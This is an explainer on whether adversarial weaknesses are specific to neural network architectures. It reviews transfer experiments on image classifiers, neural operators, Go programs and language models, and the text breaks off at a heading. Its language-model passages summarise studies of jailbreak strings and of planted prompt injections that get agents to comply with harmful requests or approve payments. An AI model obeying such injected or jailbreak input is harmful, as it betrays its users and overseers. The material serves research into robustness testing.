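# Are adversarial vulnerabilities specific to particular architectures?

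## What it means for a weakness to belong to an architecture

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through a series of layers. An adversarial vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit by choosing the input. Researchers have found such weaknesses in image classifiers, language models and programs that play the board game Go far better than any human. People often suspect that a new vulnerability comes from the network's design, or architecture. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), for instance, reports "recurring structural vulnerabilities" in transformers, the design behind most current language models. Such suspicions are sometimes right, but a list of failures in transformers cannot establish that another design would not fail in the same ways. "Specific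 to this architecture" can also mean at least three different things.

### Architecture, weights and training recipe

An architecture is the fixed design of a network's layers and the connections between them. The weights are the numbers inside those layers that training adjusts. The training recipe is everything else that shapes the finished model: the data, any altered copies of it (augmentation), the objective, the optimiser that updates the weights, and the length of training.

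*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, describes the model's design separately from its training recipe. The design has six encoder layers, six decoder layers, eight attention heads per layer and vectors of 512 numbers. The recipe for English-to-German translation has 4.5 million sentence pairs, the Adam optimiser, 100,000 training steps and a 10% rate of dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers inside the network to zero during training. Someone could change every item of that recipe and still have a transformer, though perhaps one that fails on different inputs.

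Training settings can change how severe a weakness is even when the architecture stays the same. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of the same design on texts of about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and tested them on longer ones. With weight decay, a common setting that pulls weights towards zero, performance on long texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then got worse. Without weight decay, it peaked at 44,000 steps, and the score on a test of retrieval from long texts was 55% higher.

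*Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2026) studies a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. The network has enough capacity to fit its training sequences as well as possible. Kamber and Parhi prove that, under a mild condition on the data, all the best-fitting solutions behave identically up to the training length but can differ arbitrarily beyond it. The learning rate, which scales each weight update, affected which solution training reached, and rates above a threshold led to solutions that did worse on longer sequences. Two networks with the same architecture and training data can therefore behave identically at every length seen in training and still differ in where they fail.

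However, Kamber and Parhi cite earlier work on transformers which found that large learning rates helped with longer inputs. If a training setting hurts one architecture and helps another, we can't separate how much of the weakness comes from the architecture and how much from the training recipe. A workable standard is to attribute a weakness to an architecture to the extent that it persists under reasonable changes to the training recipe and disappears when only the architecture changes.

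### How three architectures pass information along

A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every place in an image or on a board. Each result depends only on a small neighbourhood, so the network combines information from distant regions only after several layers. After ten layers of filters three pixels wide, each point depends on a region 21 pixels wide (real networks also shrink the image between layers, which widens this region faster). Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) explain in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* that this design assumes that nearby pixels matter most to each other and that a pattern should be treated the same way wherever it appears.

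A transformer lets every token gather information from other tokens directly, through attention. For each token the layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then

- multiplies the token's query with the key of every token, which gives one matching score per token;
- divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of the key, to keep them in a manageable range;
- applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one;
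- adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight.

In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes attention as a soft dictionary lookup, which returns a blend of all entries, weighted by how well their keys match, instead of the one entry whose key matches. Language models usually add a causal mask, which gives later tokens a score of minus infinity and therefore a weight of zero, so each prediction depends only on what came before. Most transformers also have a positional encoding, which supplies each token's position in the sequence.

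The vision transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues cuts an image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and treats each patch as a token. It has to learn from data most of the spatial structure that is built into a convolutional network. Trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet without strong regularisation, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. Trained on 14 to 300 million images, it matched or beat them. Even which of the two designs is more accurate therefore depends on the amount of training data.

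A state space model processes a sequence in order and keeps a memory, or state, whose size stays fixed however long the sequence gets. At each step it computes hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ, where h is the state and x the new token, and outputs yₜ = C hₜ. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made B, C and the step size, which controls how fast old content fades, depend on the current token, so that the model can retain some tokens and drop others. They contrast this with attention, which keeps the entire context uncompressed.

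That difference is a reason to expect different weaknesses. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) compared a Mamba model with a transformer of equal size and training data, and found a weakness in Mamba's recurrent memory that none of the pure transformers tested showed.

Each architecture combines several parts, though. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) points out that the vision transformer still has some locality built in, because each patch groups neighbouring pixels. Replacing a convolutional network with a vision transformer changes several things at once, and any of them could cause a difference in behaviour.

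### Adversarial inputs and regular failures

An adversarial input is one that someone chose or altered to make a model fail. The best-known example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that an image classifier recognised, worked out which direction of change in each pixel value would raise the classifier's error, and moved every value by 0.007 in that direction. That is about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier labelled it a gibbon.

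Much of the research that followed dealt only with small alterations of this kind. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue for a broader definition based on whether an adversary supplied the input. Some attackers have to leave an image looking unchanged. Others only have to preserve its content, like someone who streams a pirated boxing match and crops the frame to get past a copyright filter. Still others can submit any input they like.

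Under the broad definition, this inquiry also includes regular failures on unfamiliar inputs, because anyone who knows the rule a failure follows can trigger it at will. Kamber and Parhi tested three generations of Mamba models on texts longer than the models' 2,048-token training sequences, and the predictions got substantially worse past that length. An attacker can exploit this by pasting in a longer document, without calculating pixel changes. A user may also run into the same failure by accident, in which case it isn't an attack.

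Different architectures can also fail on long inputs for different reasons. Vasylenko and colleagues note that both transformers and recurrent models do poorly on inputs longer than those they were trained on. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of efficient alternatives to standard attention, attributes the problem to fixed attention patterns in some designs, to accumulating approximation error in others, and, in state space models, to memory dynamics that may not extend to longer sequences.

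### Three claims under one word

Suppose an attack breaks a convolutional network (the source model), and someone claims that the weakness is specific to convolution. A tester checks this claim using a transformer as the target model. The claim could mean any of the following.

- The attack does not transfer. Transfer means that the same adversarial input, unchanged, also makes the target model fail.
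- The weakness does not recur. Recurrence means that a fresh attack, a new search against the target model itself, finds the same kind of failure there.
- The rate or the pattern of failure differs. Both models have the weakness, but one fails more often, under milder attacks or on different items.

A hypothetical example shows how they differ. A convolutional network and a transformer both classify road signs, and an attacker starts with 1,000 photographs that both models classify correctly. The percentages are attack success rates, the share of attacked photographs that a model misclassifies.

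| Test | Convolutional network | Transformer | Is the weakness specific to the convolutional network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images altered against the convolutional network, shown to both | 95% | 4% | Yes, in the sense of transfer |
| Fresh attack on each model, same limit on the alteration | 95% | 93% | No, in the sense of recurrence |
| Fresh attack on each model, a quarter of that limit | 70% | 31% | Yes, in the sense of rate |

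An architecture can resist an attack developed against a different architecture and still be vulnerable to one trained against it directly. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) took an adversary trained to beat a convolutional Go program and played it against a program built on a vision transformer. The adversary won 2.5% of games. After further training against the transformer, it won 78%, even though the transformer was now searching far more deeply before each move.

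An input that transfers shows that the target model has the weakness, so a fresh attack is hardly needed. The target may still have the weakness if the input fails to transfer. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) conclude in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* that a defence might therefore stop transferred attacks on a model that remains vulnerable to direct ones. The hardest claim to establish is that a weakness does not recur in another model, because a fresh attack that finds nothing may have been too weak.

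Even a clear result on all three counts would not show that the architecture is responsible, because the two road-sign classifiers might have trained on different images or for different lengths of time.

### What depends on the answer

In practice, changing the architecture repairs a weakness only if the weakness does not recur under new attacks, since a determined attacker will not stop at old inputs. Tseng and colleagues tried switching to a vision transformer as one of three defences for Go programs, and new adversaries defeated all three. If the weakness comes from the data or the training method, an expensive change of design may only delay an attacker until a new search succeeds.

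The other question is whether running different architectures side by side gives protection, for example by raising an alarm when they disagree. The attacker then needs one input that fools all the models together. Low transfer is encouraging but doesn't prove that such an input is hard to find, because the attacker can search against the whole group. Recurrence doesn't prove that one exists, because each model may be fooled by its own inputs while no single input fools them all. In the invented example, nobody has run the joint attack, so the table doesn't show whether the pair would be safer than either model alone.

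Combining several networks may not protect them against adversarial attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks that had the same design but different random starting points and random choices during training. Attacks aimed at the whole group made it misread 91.1% of handwritten digits, and attacks aimed at just one member made it misread 87.9%. A group with different designs might do better. But *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that an input optimised to fool five models at once is also more likely to fool a sixth that the attacker never used.

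### The order of tests

It makes sense to start with the cheapest test and let each later one remove an explanation that the earlier ones left standing.

1. Try the existing adversarial inputs on the second architecture. Success shows at once that the weakness is shared.
2. If they fail, attack the second architecture afresh, with at least as much effort as the original attack took.
3. If a difference remains, train both architectures on the same data with recipes as close as possible, and compare again.
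4. Change one component, such as the positional encoding, and leave the rest of the network alone. This can tie the weakness to a part instead of a label.
5. Test other model families, because a result from one pair of designs may not extend to a third.
6. Check whether the architectures fail on the same items more often than their accuracies alone would produce (error consistency). Two models with equal failure rates can still make quite different mistakes.
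7. Look for the cause. If architectures share a weakness, it may come from the data, from the training method or from something common to learned systems in general, and each of these calls for a different repair.

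## Testing whether an attack on one model works on another

A transfer test runs the inputs that fooled the source model on the target model, which doesn't require access to the target's weights. But an attack can fail on the target for many reasons besides architecture, so the result means little without a few comparisons.

### How to run the test

1. Collect inputs and keep those that every model in the comparison gets right before any attack.
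2. Attack the source model on each of them, with a fixed limit on the size of the alteration, and note which attacks succeed.
3. Show the successful inputs to the target model and count how many it gets wrong.
4. Add random noise of the same size to the same original inputs, and count how many of those the target gets wrong.
5. Train a twin of the source model, with the same architecture, data and recipe but a different random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples). Show it the successful inputs too.

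Without step 1, a target's ordinary errors can be mistaken for transfer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered handwritten digits to fool a small neural network, then tested a simple linear classifier on them. The linear classifier misread 21.1% of the altered digits, but it also misread 21.2% of the unaltered ones, so its errors are not evidence of transfer.

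People often leave out the twin, a second model with the same architecture as the source, because it means training another model. But testing a twin is the only way to find out how much transfer to expect when the architecture stays the same. In a made-up example, a tester starts with 1,000 photographs, and the source, its twin and a model with another architecture all classify 900 of them correctly. The attack makes the source misclassify 810 of those 900. The tester then runs the other two models on the attacked versions of those 810.

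| What the model sees | Failures out of 810 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Twin, attacked images | 567 | 70% |
| Other architecture, attacked images | 243 | 30% |
| Other architecture, random noise of equal size | 16 | 2% |

On the other architecture, 70% of the attacks fail, but 30% also fail on the twin, which has the same design as the source. The difference in architecture can therefore explain only the gap between those two rates, and only if the two designs had comparable training. The attacks still succeed 30% of the time on the other architecture, far above the 2% for noise, so the two architectures clearly share part of the weakness.

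The transfer rate also depends on the denominator. The 243 failures are 30% of the attacks that worked on the source, but only 27% of the 900 attempts. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts only cases in which the source attack worked. *JevOut* (2026), which studies how added context flips the choices of decision-making models, includes failed source attacks in the denominator and reports transfer of 21 to 31% for a range of model pairs. Counting only successful source attacks is better for testing whether two models share a weakness, while counting every attempt shows what an attacker could expect in practice. The two rates differ more when the source attack is weak. If it had worked on the source for 90 of the 900 images and 27 of those had transferred, the rate would be 30% of successful source attacks but 3% of all attempts.

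### Targeted and untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker picked beforehand. ImageNet, the usual test set for image classifiers, has 1,000 classes, so 999 answers count as success for an untargeted attack and one for a targeted attack.

Targeted attacks transfer far less than untargeted ones because the second model must give the specific wrong label the attacker chose. If an attacker alters a picture of a dog until the source model labels it a hippopotamus, the same alteration may well push a second model away from "dog", but that model could end up at "bear". This counts as untargeted transfer but not as targeted transfer. Targeted transfer requires both models to respond to the alteration in the same way, so it is better evidence that they share a specific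 flaw.

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that, on ImageNet, untargeted attacks made with existing methods transferred between models, but very few targeted ones did. More targeted attacks transferred when they were designed to fool several source models at once.

Targeted attacks from convolutional networks on transformers still transfer poorly, though their success rate depends heavily on the attack. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports attacks from ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on four transformer-based classifiers. The plain version of the attack produced the chosen label on a standard vision transformer 0.6% of the time, and a stronger version did so 6.4% of the time. On Visformer, another transformer-based design, the rates were 4.8% and 24.4%. A tester with only the plain attack could easily have concluded that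 the vision transformer was immune. Visformer's higher rate also suggests that transformers shouldn't be treated as a single group. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) found the same contrast between these models but did not explain it.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) reports how often untargeted attacks made on a vision transformer fooled other models. One existing method fooled other transformers 22 to 62% of the time and ordinary convolutional networks 14 to 35% of the time. So transfer tends to be higher within the same architecture family, but the ranges overlap.

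The rule about targeted attacks has at least one apparent exception. *NatADiff* (2025), which generates altered images with a diffusion model, found that untargeted attacks did better on every classifier except ViT-H, a very large vision transformer. But the targeted attacks on ViT-H left visible artefacts that badly degraded the images and inflated the success rate. When an attack degrades an image that much, a second model's failure to classify it is little evidence that the two models share a weakness.

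### From handwritten digits to 69 image classifiers

Szegedy and colleagues also ran an early experiment that varied design and data separately. They split 60,000 training digits into halves and trained two small networks with different layer sizes on one half. They trained a third network, with the same layer sizes as the first, on the other half. They then altered test digits just enough to fool the first network every time.

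The network with different layer sizes misread 26.2% of these digits, while the network with the same layer sizes but different training data misread only 5.9%. Random noise of similar size led to error rates of 2.2 to 2.6%, about the same as the networks' normal rate. Changing the training data therefore reduced the attack's success more than changing the layer sizes did. The design change was modest, though, because all three networks were fully connected, meaning every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before.

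These percentages depended heavily on the size of the alteration. When Szegedy and colleagues increased it from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, transfer rose from 26.2% to 98% for models with other layer sizes and from 5.9% to 43% for models trained on other data. The effect of noise barely changed. An attack that only just fools the model it was made for may fail on another model with nearly the same weakness, so it makes sense to report transfer at several alteration sizes.

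Later researchers turned the test around and used transfer to measure how alike two architectures are. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, compared 69 ImageNet classifiers this way. For each pair they kept the images that both models got right, attacked each model, and tried the results on the other. Their similarity score is

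score = ln(100 × average transfer rate in the two directions).

A pair with complete transfer scores ln(100), or about 4.61. Hwang and colleagues also trained many copies of two designs, ResNet-50 and ViT-S, a small vision transformer. This let them compare copies of the same design, which most studies don't do. The approximate transfer rates, converted back from their average scores, are as follows.

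| What differs between the two models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 69% | 67% |
| Optimiser settings, such as learning rate | 57% | 68% |
| Training regime, such as augmentation or type of supervision | 26% | 31% |
| Architecture (average over all 69 models) | 15% | 15% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture makes more difference than training. That is true of the averages, but training accounts for a lot. With the architecture fixed, a new training regime alone cut transfer from about two thirds to under a third. The 69 models also differ from one another in seed, in optimiser settings and to some extent in training regime, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge. The fall from 68% to 15% is therefore not purely an effect of architecture. (They did limit the comparison to models with 79 to 83% accuracy, and left out those with unusual training such as extra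 data.)

They then compared 13 features of each model to see which were associated with low transfer. The basic type (convolutional, transformer or MLP-Mixer) mattered most. The design of the input layer, which first turns pixels into features, mattered about as much as basic components such as attention layers. The use of efficient variants of convolution hardly mattered.

Hwang and colleagues sorted the models into ten groups by how attacks transferred between them, and the groups did not exactly match the usual architecture labels. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, landed among transformers that, like it, cut the image into 4-by-4 patches at the input layer. A vision transformer with 32-by-32 patches landed in a group made up mostly of convolutional networks. When attacks transfer poorly between a convolutional network and a transformer, the input layer is one of the first things to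 check.

Models with low attack transfer between them also made slightly different mistakes on ordinary images. Averaging five models from five different groups removed 14.1% of the average member's errors, compared with 12.6% for five models from a single group.

### Adversarially trained sources

Adversarial training, in which a model learns to resist attacks by training on attacked inputs, has a large effect on transfer. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) built a collection of 36 image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. They used eight of these models to attack 2,000 images, changing each pixel by at most 16 of its 255 brightness levels, and tested the altered images on sixteen larger models. The table gives the average accuracy of these target models, so lower accuracy means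 more transfer. The top row averages the paper's figures for individual models.

| Images shown | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Attacks from standard sources | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Attacks from adversarially trained sources | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained targets lost only 16 percentage points of accuracy against attacks from standard models, but 51 against attacks from other adversarially trained models. Awad and colleagues single out this last combination as the strongest. It left the lowest final accuracy, but the adversarially trained targets also started lower, because the images weren't filtered to those that both models get right. Attacks from adversarially trained models lowered the accuracy of standard and adversarially trained targets by about the same number of points.

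The pattern held within and across architectures. Among adversarially trained models, attacks from one convolutional network on another left an average accuracy of 9%, and attacks from a small vision transformer on a larger one left 7%. Attacks from convolutional networks on the vision transformer left 19%, and attacks in the other direction left 24%. Targets were thus roughly 10 to 17 points more accurate when the attack came from the other architecture. The source's training made more difference here than whether its architecture matched, since switching from standard to adversarially trained sources lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained targets by 35 points.

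When the target was a standard model from the same family as the source, however, attacks from a standard source often worked better than attacks from an adversarially trained one. For example, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201 are smaller and larger versions of the same convolutional design. Attacks from the standard DenseNet-121 reduced the standard DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.5%, while attacks from the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 reduced it to 12%. The standard source also did better in the EfficientNet and vision transformer pairs.

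Testing with a single standard source model therefore isn't enough. A target that has had adversarial training may appear highly resistant until the source is adversarially trained too. The architecture comparison by Awad and colleagues is also limited because they had to train their vision transformers with a different optimiser and schedule from their convolutional networks.

Transfer also depends on the data, so a transfer rate measured on one dataset is a poor guide to the rate on another, even for the same architectures. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tested medical image classifiers and found that attacks transferred between convolutional networks 95.4% of the time on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images, but 52.8% of the time on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. The rates between vision transformers were 84.5 to 100%. The CheXpert figure is low partly because the source attack was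 weaker there, succeeding only 79.6% of the time even when applied directly to the convolutional networks.

### Neural operators with matched training

Most of these comparisons mix differences in design with differences in training. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, March 2026) largely avoids this by comparing four designs of neural operator trained on the same data with the same procedure. Neural operators are networks that engineers use as a fast substitute for physics simulations. These four predicted the pressure and flow inside a heat exchanger from 102 input values, and their errors on normal inputs were all between 1.3 and 1.5%.

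Roy and colleagues took attacks that succeeded on each design and tried them on the others. Each attack changed a single input, keeping it within one standard deviation of its usual value, and succeeded if the predicted field changed by more than 30%.

- Attacks on S-DeepONet, which reads part of its input in sequence through a recurrent memory, worked 83% of the time on S-DeepONet itself and 2 to 6% of the time on the other designs.
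- Attacks on MIMONet and NOMAD, which have no such memory, transferred 9 to 36% of the time.
- Attacks on POD-DeepONet, which builds its predictions from a small set of fixed patterns, transferred 6 to 12% of the time.

Random changes succeeded in 0 to 8.7% of cases, depending on the design and the number of inputs changed, so the attacks with the lowest transfer rates may work little better than random changes.

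Roy and colleagues attribute S-DeepONet's low transfer to its recurrent memory, which is plausible but doesn't fit all of their data. The memory processes 100 heat readings along the wall, but 79% of the successful single-input attacks on S-DeepONet changed the inlet velocity or temperature instead, as did every such attack on the other designs. The experiment also didn't include a retrained copy of the same design, so it is unclear how many attacks on one S-DeepONet would work on another. At the 30% threshold, fresh single-input attacks succeeded on only 9 to 25% of the 310 test cases, so each transfer rate may be based on a few dozen attacks.

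The other designs were still vulnerable, even though attacks transferred poorly to them. When Roy and colleagues targeted each design with a new attack and allowed ten changed inputs, they pushed the error above 20% in 72 to 100% of cases, whatever the design. They suggest running several designs together as a defence, but leave testing this to later work.

### When even a twin resists

In Hwang and colleagues' experiment, about two thirds of attacks carried over to a twin, but the rate can be much lower. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2025) studies small transformers on a toy task. The model reads example inputs and outputs that follow a linear rule, then predicts the output for a new input. The attacker changes a few of the examples so that the model predicts a number the attacker has chosen,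 which makes this a targeted attack.

Anwar and colleagues found that attacks generally worked on the transformers they were designed for. They then tried the same attacks on transformers that differed only in the random seed. The attacks transferred well between models with three or six layers, but transfer got steadily worse as the models grew, even though models of the same size did equally well on ordinary inputs. Attacks on large models also transferred poorly to transformers of other depths. The same architecture and training procedure may therefore produce networks that solve the task differently.

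They also compared transformers with two classical methods for the same problem: ordinary least squares, which finds the best-fitting line directly, and a single step of gradient descent, which moves an initial guess towards it. Attacks derived for the single step transferred to standard transformers only as untargeted attacks, making the predictions badly wrong without bringing them to the attacker's chosen number. Attacks on least squares worked on some of the transformers, but attacks on transformers worked poorly on least squares.

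Anwar and colleagues take this as evidence that transformers don't simply carry out either classical method, contrary to some earlier proposals. For larger transformers, though, failed transfer is weak evidence for that conclusion, because it also occurs between two transformers with the same design. A tester who hadn't compared two such transformers would probably have attributed the failure to a difference in architecture.

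### Language models

Most transfer studies of language models concern attacks on safeguards, in which an input gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Nearly all the models in these studies are transformers, so the studies show how much transfer varies when the basic architecture stays the same, but they can't show how transformers compare with other designs.

Earlier work had suggested that the same string of text, found by automated search and added to a request by an attacker, could work on many models. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested such strings on 13 open models and measured how much each string raised the rate of harmful answers compared with the same requests without it. This baseline partly serves as a noise control, although a random string of equal length would be a closer one.

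Attacks transferred inconsistently between models. Adversarial strings made on several groups of source models somewhat increased harmful answers from MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but on average did not increase them from three of the other models. Strings did not reliably transfer between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 in either direction.

What separated resistant from weak models was mostly their safety training. Six of the 13 had gone through preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, and these were very hard to attack. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers refused plain harmful requests but gave way easily under attack. Since models on both sides of the divide were transformers, the architecture can't explain it. (The divide isn't perfect: OpenChat-3.5-7B had no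 preference optimisation and still withstood some transferred attacks.)

Attacks can also seem to transfer well within a model family because the target is vulnerable to attacks from any source. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports transfer rates between 19 language models. At most 1% of attacks from any source succeeded on Llama-3 and Phi-2, while 60 to 82% succeeded on NeuralChat, depending on the source. The paper gives the 72% rate from Mistral to NeuralChat as an example of high transfer within a family, but that rate is ordinary for attacks on NeuralChat, and the rate from NeuralChat to Mistral was 25%. Before drawing conclusions from one pair's rate, a tester should compare it with the rates from all the other sources to the same target.

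*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* studies instructions that an attacker plants in material an AI agent will read. Attacks made separately for each task on Qwen3-4B succeeded 61.3% of the time on that model, 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B, 24.4% on Qwen3-235B, and 1.9% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A more general version of the attack reached 7.7% on Gemini. The paper concludes that these attacks largely fail across "architectural and training boundaries". The results don't show which of the two is responsible, because switching model families changes the architecture, training data, tokeniser and safety training together. However, the attacks worked about equally well on the two larger Qwen models, although only Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. This hints that this particular difference in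 architecture had little effect.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a better predictor of transfer than model family. They ran 10,329 attacks on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with ten responses per attack, and compared all 380 ordered pairs of models. To measure similarity, they gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which prompts had close internal representations. Two models count as similar if largely the same prompts are close together in both.

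For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues measured how well an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Transfer was never weak between highly similar models, but it was strong between some dissimilar ones, so similarity seems to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary. They also made models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless questions. Attacks then transferred better between the two, which suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer.

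Their measure captures whether the same attacks rank highly on both models, but not how often attacks succeed overall, so two models could agree on the ranking while one is much harder to break. The link with similarity looks less dependable in image classifiers. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) could predict transfer between convolutional networks from how similar the networks were for some types of attack, but the results varied a good deal across subsets of the data.

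How well an attack transfers also depends on its strength, as 2026 studies of commercial models show. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition to mislead AI agents. The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, worked 44 to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that beat weak models mostly worked only on other weak models. A tester who starts from a robust model will therefore see much more transfer than one who starts from a weak model, even if both test the same set of architectures.

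*APort Vault* (2026) replayed a mostly unselected set of 2,809 attacks on 14 models, trying to get AI agents to approve payments they should refuse. Only ten single-message attacks worked on any model, and each worked on exactly one. Of the 73 longer exchanges that worked on at least one model, 40 worked on two or more, and none worked on more than five. The paper concludes that a company that switches models to escape a known attack would probably escape that attack but "gain no general protection".

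### Why a failed transfer proves little

An attack may fail to transfer because it was weak on the source model. When Meade and colleagues searched for strings using the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the strings raised the rate of harmful answers on that model by an average of only 4 percentage points, so their failure on other models is no evidence about those models. The quality of an attack can also depend on the architecture, so using one method throughout can favour some designs over others. Roy and colleagues compared an evolutionary search, which needs only a model's outputs, with a standard attack that follows the model's gradients. On POD-DeepONet, the evolutionary search succeeded 34% of the time and the gradient attack at most 6%. On NOMAD, with ten inputs changed, the gradient attack did better, at 82% against 66%.

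The target may also receive a different input from the one the attacker built. Language models split text into tokens differently, so the same string can become different token sequences in the source and the target. Meade and colleagues could not search for a joint attack on Llama 2 and Gemma because their tokenisers differ. Image models have a similar problem with scaling. Awad and colleagues found that some classifiers expect pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from −1 to 1. A change of 1 is invisible on the first scale but covers half the range on the second. Awad and colleagues built the conversion between scales into every model before comparing them.

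Chance also affects the results, at least for language models, which can answer the same input differently each time. In the public competition, successful attacks often failed when the organisers reran them on the same model. If an attack works only half the time when rerun on its source model, a 40% success rate on another model is close to full transfer. Researchers can account for this by rerunning every attack on the source model and sampling several responses from each model, as Angell and colleagues did.

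Finally, testing with only one source model may miss attacks that would transfer from another. OpenChat withstood attacks from the Vicuna and Guanaco models in Meade and colleagues' tests, but in *AnchorRep*, 73% of attacks from Starling, a member of its own family, succeeded against it. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) recommend using more than two sources, preferably five or more, with at least one similar to the target and at least one dissimilar. They also argue that no set of sources can cover every possible attack. Even if the attacks from every source fail, the tester still has to attack the target directly.

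## Attacking the second architecture afresh: the Go experiment

When old attacks fail on a new architecture, the next step is to develop a new attack against it. The best worked example is from the board game Go. Researchers found a weakness in convolutional Go programs, someone proposed that convolution caused it, and several of the same researchers then built a strong Go-playing transformer to test that explanation.

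### The game and the ring trick

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of the same colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group. A player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. Much of the skill is in judging early which groups will avoid capture.

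KataGo is a leading open-source Go program. Its creator, David Wu, explains how it works in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes a board position and outputs the most plausible next moves and each player's chance of winning. A search then plays those moves forward and uses the network to evaluate the positions that follow. The number of visits is roughly how many positions the search examines before each move. KataGo trains on games against itself, and each round of training makes the network more likely to suggest the moves that the search ranked highest.

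In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query the copy's network but had no access to its weights, and it trained only on its own moves so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting far stronger than any human. At 10 million visits, where one move can take over an hour on a high-end home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games.

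To win, the adversary builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group, but it doesn't. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses just one move before the adversary captures the ring.

Other programs have the same weakness, although the adversary itself rarely beats them. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both convolutional. But a Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and used it to beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other people have since used it against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. The adversary's win rates are low partly because it plans its moves using KataGo's network, so it mispredicts other opponents' replies.

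### Why people suspected convolution

These programs share a convolutional design, and David Wu suggested how that could cause the weakness. The network may learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is alive, and that rule may fail on large groups such as these rings.

In the Go Magic interview, Wu gives an example of a rule that fails in this way. An eye only counts if the opponent can't break up the stones around it, and players usually judge this from the four points diagonal to the eye. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is probably false. But when the group forms a ring, the stones on either side of the eye also connect around the ring, so an eye that looks false can be real. A small filter can't detect that connection, so a convolutional network needs many layers to carry the information around the board.

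The example shows why a local rule would fail on rings, but it isn't quite the mistake that the adversary exploits. The diagonal rule makes a living ring look dead, whereas KataGo treats a doomed ring as safe. KataGo also isn't purely local. Wu added a mechanism that gathers information from the whole board within a single layer, and the weakness is there anyway. (A general summary of the board may not reveal whether particular stones form a ring, so this doesn't sink the hypothesis.)

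### Building a transformer to attack

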